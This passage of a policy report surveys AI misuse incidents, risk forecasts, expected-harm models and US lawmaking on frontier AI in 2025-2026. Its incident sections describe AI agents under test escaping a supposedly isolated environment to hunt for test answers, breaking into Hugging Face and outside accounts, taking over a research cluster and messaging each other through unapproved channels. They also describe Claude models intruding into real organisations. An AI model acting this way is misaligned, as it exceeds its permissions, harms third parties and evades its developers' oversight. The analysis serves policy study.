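Cases involving physical weapons are rarer. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after allegedly researching explosives with a chatbot. Only the bomber died. Prosecutors then charged an alleged accomplice with material support for terrorism, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). The defendant died in custody a few weeks later, before trial.

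The most advanced weapons project in Anthropic's 2026 report was in northern Yemen, where a team used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. Claude's filters blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the team had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

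Anthropic also described five biology cases involving working scientists, none of whom it alleges meant harm. In May 2026 its filters blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the authorities, the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models.

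In another case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu that had adapted to mammals. The filters limited this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. For a third user, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

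These cases are worrying but legally ambiguous. Work that could produce a weapon could also produce a vaccine, and the Biological Weapons Convention permits vaccine work. Prosecutors have not charged anyone in the cases in Anthropic's report with trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it does not regard the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

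On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and searched for the answers to the test.

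They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had earlier reported that they used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

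OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. A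 third broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

### Whether the companies had to report

State laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026, first published in Lawfare). The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm, so OpenAI had to report the attack only if it fell under their exception for models that deceive their developers. That exception has three conditions, and the attack may not have met them all.

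First, the model must have used deception to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got round controls, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide it. Second, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. It probably did, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not honesty. Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

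A regulator could use OpenAI's later findings to argue otherwise. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and found that the agents had communicated through unapproved channels. But the regulator would have had those findings only after the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. The Claude intrusions fit the exception even less well, because Claude mostly believed it was doing its assigned exercise and was not trying to deceive Anthropic.

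Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and would not have had to explain how hard the test environment was to escape or whether the company had seen earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena would widen the reporting duty to include unexpected events and serious security failures, and let officials ask follow-up questions. To limit the burden, they would allow slower reporting of less urgent incidents and protect confidential information. They also point out that under a voluntary system, a company that discloses more invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

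Members of Congress introduced AI security bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). The FTC and the European Commission opened inquiries in the autumn. A Lawfare contributor warned against treating the attack simply as proof that regulation is needed, noting that the government had already used export controls to take models off the market.

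### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can break out of a test and into another company without human direction. The Yemeni case shows that people have used a commercial chatbot for serious missile engineering despite its safeguards.

It is much harder to learn from such cases how often something happens. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report for being notable and new, not for being typical. Its review of cyber tests is more informative because it gives a total. Of the 141,006 test runs examined, six led to a real intrusion, or about one in 23,500. But the tests used weakened safeguards, and those six runs also had a faulty setup, so the rate is a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

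There is no comparable total for deliberate misuse. The closest figure comes from a 30-day search by Anthropic for activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could find only users whom Anthropic had connected to those institutions.

A case also cannot show directly what would have happened without AI. The South Korean theft ring comes closest, because its alleged leader adopted AI tools partway through. In the year before that, the group broke into roughly 30 organisations, or two or three a month. With AI, he broke into about 40 a month, about 16 times the earlier rate. Part of this increase may have other causes. He had gained a year's experience, he may have switched to easier targets, and recent break-ins are easier for police to trace.

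Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report relied on an entirely new kind of technique. More people with more time could probably have carried out the same attacks, so AI mainly added volume. Volume still matters for catastrophic risk. An attacker who can break into one supplier and then quickly work through 200 of its customers is closer to causing billions of dollars in damage than one who has to study each network by hand.

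### Relying on the companies' own accounts

Claude appears in many of these cases partly because Anthropic publishes more about misuse than most developers do. The cases therefore don't show that criminals prefer Claude, or that a developer with no published cases has no criminal users. Nobody can publish a similar report about an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

Companies also have mixed motives for reporting misuse. A report can embarrass a developer and help people sue it, but it can also make the developer look vigilant and its models look powerful. In its September report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities, an accusation in which it has a commercial interest. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair for the biology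 cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and techniques to protect scientists who may be innocent, which leaves outsiders unable to check its judgement.

Other cases have better support. Hugging Face detected the OpenAI agents itself, Gambit Security found the Mexican attack, and Microsoft had independently described the Russian-linked group's method of infecting hotel guests' devices. OpenAI also let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. METR (2026), which took part, said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions except where their report noted it. The review focused on one week in July, and Forlini (2026) pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

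In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons and had received detailed, workable answers, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Such questions had begun to surge a year earlier. Experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cautioned that such answers do not replace materials and laboratory practice.

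The Journal's report raised the question of whether OpenAI should have told the police about these users. Many of them were probably only curious, and a duty to report everyone who asks about ricin would overwhelm investigators with false alarms and expose private conversations. A narrower duty could cover users who also describe a target or try to buy materials. At present, the company mostly decides whether to report a user.

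### Whether the absence of a catastrophe is evidence that the law works

None of these incidents caused mass casualties, but capable models are so new that this is only slightly reassuring. Suppose that two years ago someone thought AI was equally likely to pose no risk of a mass-casualty attack or a 5 percent risk each year. Two years without an attack should raise their confidence that there is no risk from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

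Even if the risk has been low, that may be because potential attackers lacked motive or skill rather than because of the law. Developers' voluntary safeguards have also stopped some requests, and the Yemeni rocket apparently failed because of an engineering problem.

A record of police stopping AI-assisted plots before anyone was hurt would be better evidence that existing law is enough. Few such cases are public, though others may be secret. The Japanese ransomware arrest is a good example of police acting early. But South Korean police made their case after 13 months and about 90 victims, and the Palm Springs charge came after the bomb. A late arrest is still worthwhile for theft, because victims can recover and the thief cannot strike again, but it would do much less good after the release of a contagious pathogen.

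## What forecasts and risk models add

Policymakers cannot get a probability of catastrophic misuse from the incident record, so they have to rely on judgement. Some researchers ask experts and skilled forecasters for a figure directly. Others split an attack into parts, estimate each part and multiply the results.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting exam.

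Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study.

After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median estimate was again 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. The panels had a different make-up, and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Even so, passing the test probably mattered less than the first panel had expected.

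This panel overestimated how well novices would do in Active Site's laboratory trial. Virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for superforecasters and an actual rate of about 5 percent. Forecasters have made errors in both directions, since the first panel underestimated how soon models would do well on exams.

Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a future trial in which half the participants succeeded, the median rose to 1.3 percent.

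Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. The question also covered accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, so even an accurate forecast would overstate the risk of deliberate attack.

The forecasts are more useful for comparing policies. In the 2025 study, experts estimated the risk in a world where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

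That estimate also assumes that frontier models must be closed and that the major economies require screening. Neither rule is in place today, so the forecast supports adding rules more than relying on the current ones.

### Surveys about AI disasters in general

Broader surveys give much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they put the chance that AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21 percent if companies stay on their current course. Spread evenly, that is between 4 and 5 percent a year. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

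The same experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent. The risks clearly overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but the calculation is a reason to treat each figure with caution.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked a different panel how likely it was that any AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The experts' figure works out to about 4 percent a year. That is close to what the panel discussed above gave for misuse alone, although that panel's question set a death threshold 20,000 times higher. The choice of experts and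 the wording of the question evidently affect the answer a great deal.

### How an expected-harm model works

A model makes such disagreements easier to locate, because people have to state each assumption separately. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm that AI adds in a year with this formula:

Added harm = *s* × the sum, over all attack paths, of (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

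An attack path is one way of causing harm, such as ransomware against hospitals. *N* is the number of attempts a year on that path, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 means that attackers have the AI model, and 0 means that they don't. The multiplier *s* adjusts for the release condition, which is how the developer makes the model available. It equals 1 when anyone can use the model through an online service.

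Here is one path with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*N*) | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of success (*P*) | 10% | 20% |
| Harm per success (*h*) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $60 million |

With public access, AI adds $40 million in harm a year. Restricting the model to vetted users would reduce this to $400,000 if it cut *s* to 0.01. Publishing the weights, for which Anterola and colleagues set *s* at 2, would raise it to $80 million.

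### The estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, using its success rate on a simulated company network. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided that sum among ten paths, from stealing passwords to attacking whole countries.

| Release condition | Added harm a year |
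|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compared these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. The total for public access, $67.9 billion, is almost 70 times as high. To stay below the benchmark, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of that level. Refusals alone are unlikely to achieve this, since even GPT-6 Astra lets through about one forbidden cyber request in twelve.

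Most of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own estimates, including how the $500 billion divides among the paths and how much each release condition reduces exposure. They describe the results as illustrative and warn against using them to decide on a release.

The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, as they acknowledge. The law's $1 billion refers to property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for a great many separate crimes. About 73 percent of it comes from common offences such as phishing, payment fraud and ransomware against small businesses. These offences cause serious harm but are not catastrophic misuse.

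Only two of the ten paths involve attacks that cost $3 billion or more each. Together they account for about $10 million of the added harm, or roughly one extra attack of that size every 380 years. But the starting figures for these paths are hard to believe. They imply about seven successful attacks of that size every year without help from AI, while the public record contains only a handful in total, such as NotPetya in 2017. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether the risk of a cyber catastrophe is high or low.

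The total also depends little on hacking skill. An AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year on these assumptions, so almost any useful chatbot would exceed the benchmark. Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that avoids this problem by using test results instead of dollar totals.

The calculation omits one factor that would raise its total and one that would lower it. It counts only extra attacks, not the greater success of attacks that would have happened anyway. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 5,000 extra attempts, of which 60 percent succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 percent, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out how AI could help defenders. If defensive AI cancelled all the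 added harm from common crime, $18.25 billion would remain.

### Asking specialists for the inputs

It would be better to take inputs from a group of specialists and carry their uncertainty through to the result. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Of the 43 security experts they approached, nine agreed to take part, and these nine worked on one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. The experts estimated how many people would attack, how often, how likely each step was to succeed and how much damage would follow, given an AI that could solve test problems of a certain difficulty. They then discussed and revised their estimates.

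This took the experts so much time that Murray and colleagues had a language model simulate five different security experts for the other eight scenarios. A computer drew random values from each expert's range to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

The best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell for espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this decline came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The increases came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios and from a higher chance of success per attack in others.

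On the scenario both groups assessed, human experts sometimes predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The two groups gave similar chances of success for each step but disagreed about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. This is a problem for policy because capability tests provide evidence about the chance of success but very little about the number of attackers or the damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

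Their figures for more advanced AI are probably closer to present conditions than those for late 2025, when the best model solved 55 percent of the problems in Cybench, one of their two test sets. By mid-2026 the best score was about 93 percent, according to Anterola and colleagues.

### Why biology is harder to model

Anterola and colleagues also tried their method on biological weapons but decided not to produce a number. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to check a model against breach reports and insurance claims. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody has observed a rate of attempts, a rate of success or a typical death toll, so experts can refine their guesses but cannot test them against data.

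A good indicator would cover every stage of an attack, be hard enough that models can still improve on it, and have support from more than one company. No existing test meets all three criteria. Exams mostly measure the early, informational stages. Anthropic's trials with biologists cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

Help with a later stage of an attack may raise the overall risk more than help with an early one. Suppose an attack has two stages, planning with a 50 percent chance of success and laboratory work with a 1 percent chance. The overall chance is 0.5 percent. Perfect planning advice would only double it, while advice that raised the laboratory figure to 10 percent would multiply it by ten. Alternative routes complicate the calculation, because an attacker who fails at one may succeed at another. A stage with two independent routes, each with a 10 percent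 chance of success, has a 19 percent chance overall.

### The risk from lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates a narrower risk, the yearly chance that one person or a very small group releases an engineered virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the likely death toll gives the expected deaths.

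In the main scenario, the AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| | Without this AI | With it, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
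| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. It is also unclear whether the scenario has occurred yet. Active Site's trial found no such gain but could not quite rule one out, and its tasks covered only part of the work Righetti has in mind.

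Existing law affects this model mainly through the share of people who try and the share who avoid being stopped. Righetti lists the share who try among the inputs with the weakest evidence. The central guess is that about three in ten million biologists with laboratory doctorates, and about three in a hundred million other science graduates, would try in a given year. Righetti assumes that AI would double the figure for the other science graduates, because more people attempt something that looks achievable.

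That interaction matters more than skill alone. If 10 percent of science graduates could make the virus instead of 1 percent, and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried, with no change in skill, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. A capability test can detect only the increase in skill, so officials who watch only test scores could miss much of an increase in risk.

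### Changing one assumption tenfold

Expert estimates often differ by a factor of ten, so a conclusion that would change if an estimate were wrong by that much is a poor basis for law.

| Conclusion | Central estimate | After a tenfold change | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds more than $1 billion a year in cyber harm | $67.9 billion | $6.8 billion, if cybercrime costs a tenth as much | Yes |
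| Restricting it to vetted users keeps the added harm below $1 billion | $0.32 billion | $3.2 billion, if ten times as much misuse gets through | No |
| AI could make a lone-attacker epidemic about seven times as likely | 0.15% to 1.05% a year | 0.015% to 0.105%, if a tenth as many people try | Yes |
| With AI, the chance of such an epidemic is about 1 percent a year | 1.05% | 0.105%, if a tenth as many people try | No |

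The failure of the second conclusion matters most to developers, because they commonly plan to restrict models with dangerous abilities to vetted users. Nobody has published the measurements that would settle it, such as how often identity checks accept a false applicant or how often monitoring misses an attack. Auditors could collect them without waiting for a disaster.

Some inputs matter less. Multiplying experts' estimates for each step of an attack on a large company gives an 8.4 percent chance of success, whereas the simulated network gave 60 percent. Using the lower figure for the paths that depend on this chance would reduce the $67.9 billion total only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. Two large errors in the same direction would matter more. If cybercrime cost a tenth as much as estimated and AI added a tenth as many attacks, public access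 would add about $0.7 billion in harm a year, which is below the benchmark.

Whether an error of this size should change policy depends on what a rule costs. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the main scenario at about $100 billion. If that is ten times too high, a rule that prevented only a tenth of the harm that remains after that correction would still be worth about $1 billion a year. A cheap measure such as DNA screening could therefore be worth having even if the estimate is badly wrong.

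The case for an expensive rule depends much more on the risk estimate. Suppose keeping a useful model from the public would halve the added harm but cost society $20 billion a year in lost benefits. On Righetti's central figure, the rule would prevent $50 billion in harm and be worth the cost. If that figure is ten times too high, the rule would prevent only $5 billion in harm, less than it costs. Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and favors safeguards aimed at dangerous uses over broad limits on AI in science and medicine.

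## What has moved lawmakers to act

Lawmakers tend to regulate a dangerous technology after an event exposes a gap in the law. They rarely have a risk estimate when they do. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but test results, incidents and warnings had led to state laws, an executive order and an export-control action that took two models off the market for 19 days.

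### Mail-order plague, anthrax letters and teenage hackers

In May 1995, a man ordered plague bacteria by mail. He hurt nobody, but Congress was alarmed that he could buy them legally, and in April 1996 it ordered controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens. Two terrorist attacks probably helped the controls pass. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway less than two months before the man placed his order. The controls were also part of a terrorism law that Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and a separate bill on mail-order bacteria might have taken much longer to pass.

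The 1996 law left an obvious gap, since a laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register. Congress closed that gap only after the anthrax letters killed five people in the autumn of 2001. Within six weeks of the first letters, it banned several groups of people from possessing listed pathogens. In June 2002 it required every laboratory that held them to register.

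The first federal computer crime law followed a near miss. In 1983 a group of young hackers from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including some at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a cancer hospital, but did little damage. The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager with a modem nearly starts a nuclear war, came out that summer, and a House committee cited it in its report on the bill. Congress passed the law in October 1984, a little over a year after the break-ins became public.

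Britain passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 after a failed prosecution. Two men had got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, and in 1988 the House of Lords confirmed that the forgery law used to charge them did not cover hacking.

Near misses can therefore be enough to prompt a law, but these examples include only cases in which one followed. Scientists exposed a gap just as clearly when they built poliovirus in 2002 and horsepox in 2017, yet the United States still has no binding screening rule for all sellers of synthetic DNA. This may be because a scientific paper frightens legislators less than a stranger who has a vial of plague bacteria.

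### California's veto and its second attempt

California came close to regulating frontier AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to outside audits. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), prepared for a state Assembly committee, it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

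Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He accepted the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when a small, specialised one might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on better evidence of what AI could do.

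That evidence was thin at the time. The RAND and OpenAI trials published that January had found no statistically significant help from AI in planning a biological attack. The bill also had powerful opponents, including OpenAI and a16z, so it is hard to know how much the evidence affected the decision.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, drew partly on developers' own test reports and found that evidence of AI helping novices with weapons had grown since its March draft. By then Anthropic had said it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on a virology exam. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

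The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the new law "fills a void Congress has left open". The law was much weaker than the bill Newsom had rejected, with no ban on dangerous releases and no compulsory audits. Because the evidence had improved and the bill had become less demanding at the same time, the passage of SB 53 does not prove that test results changed anyone's mind. At most, it suggests that test results can be enough to get a disclosure law passed.

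The European Union imposed stronger duties with less evidence of danger. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, largely because ChatGPT had made such models famous in November 2022. The Act became law in 2024.

### Mythos Preview and the June executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the Trump administration's position to that announcement. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury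 Secretary Scott Bessent then met Anthropic to discuss a response, and that Wiles pushed for a voluntary system.

This model persuaded officials when earlier test results had not, likely in part because Anthropic gave up sales by withholding it, which made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model, so officials did not have to rely on the company alone.

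President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about eight weeks after the announcement. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. A clause in the order, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

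The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, does much of the testing. *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI* describes its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, along with updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these agreements lets CAISI stop a release.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. That month, a group of senators told the White House that a rigorous and predictable review process "requires a statutory framework", according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

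### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the government took its most forceful action so far by placing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, on 9 June with safeguards for general use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on 12 June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

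The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models were available again on 1 July.

The Commerce Department's general power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Because the department's rules count disclosures to foreigners as exports, an AI model's explanation of an attack to a foreign user could arguably count as one. The department also controlled some hacking tools already. But Congress did not write the Act with chatbots in mind, and the department had generally treated letting foreigners use software on an American server as providing a service, not exporting the software. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Congress has given the president no explicit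 authority over the release of AI models.

A company that disagrees has little chance of a quick ruling, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual form of court review. The company can still bring constitutional claims, but they are slower and harder to win.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check users' passports. The evidence was a single report that someone had bypassed the safeguards. Few models could stay on sale under that standard, since even GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sometimes fail.

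### Whether the system amounts to licensing

On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress argues that this is effectively licensing. A developer shows the government its model and waits for approval, knowing what happened to a competitor. No federal law made it illegal to release GPT-5.6 without permission, as a licensing law would have. But OpenAI behaved much as it would have under such a law, so the description is fair for large American companies as long as the threat is credible.

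The more serious complaint is that this system lacks the published standards, written reasons and right of appeal found in a normal licensing scheme. The Center for American Progress warns that without them, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company while approving its competitor. It points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Even so, the center accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models. It wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure and court review.

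The episode gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, because officials stopped public access to a model within three days of its launch. But the order worked only because the model ran on Anthropic's servers and Anthropic complied, so it would not have worked on an open-weight model.

### Bills after the July break-ins

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

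One supporter of the bill, quoted in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's office, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". But a kill switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and OpenAI was slow to notice the July attack. A kill switch is also an imprecise response to deliberate misuse, because a company can close one criminal's account without cutting off every other customer. The bill's main benefit might be to give orders like the one of 12 June a clear legal basis.

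Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. They had released a 269-page draft on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the break-ins do not explain the bill's origin. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to write risk plans before releasing new models and to report safety incidents to CAISI. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year. Rep. Trahan's office's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts CAISI's existing budget at $15 million. That entire budget would pay for about eight laboratory trials like Active Site's.

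The July version covered developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and put heavier duties on those that spent the most on AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours, including three kinds that were reportable even if they caused no harm. This would have narrowed the gap in SB 53's coverage of incidents that have not yet hurt anyone.

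The bill left much of the substance to a new official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have to decide what a safety framework must contain and who could work as an outside verifier. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created this post in a single line among its definitions.

Other bills focus on different evidence. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a bill that would create an AI Risk Board and define a frontier model by its ability to perform dangerous tasks, with no computing threshold. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model, though nobody could be sure a model was covered until someone had tested it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop new ones. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the bill responds to a July statement in which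 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow the automation of AI research.

### The September warnings and the stalled Senate talks

In early September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Outsiders can't check such warnings the way they can a test score, but the employees may have seen unreleased models and internal results.

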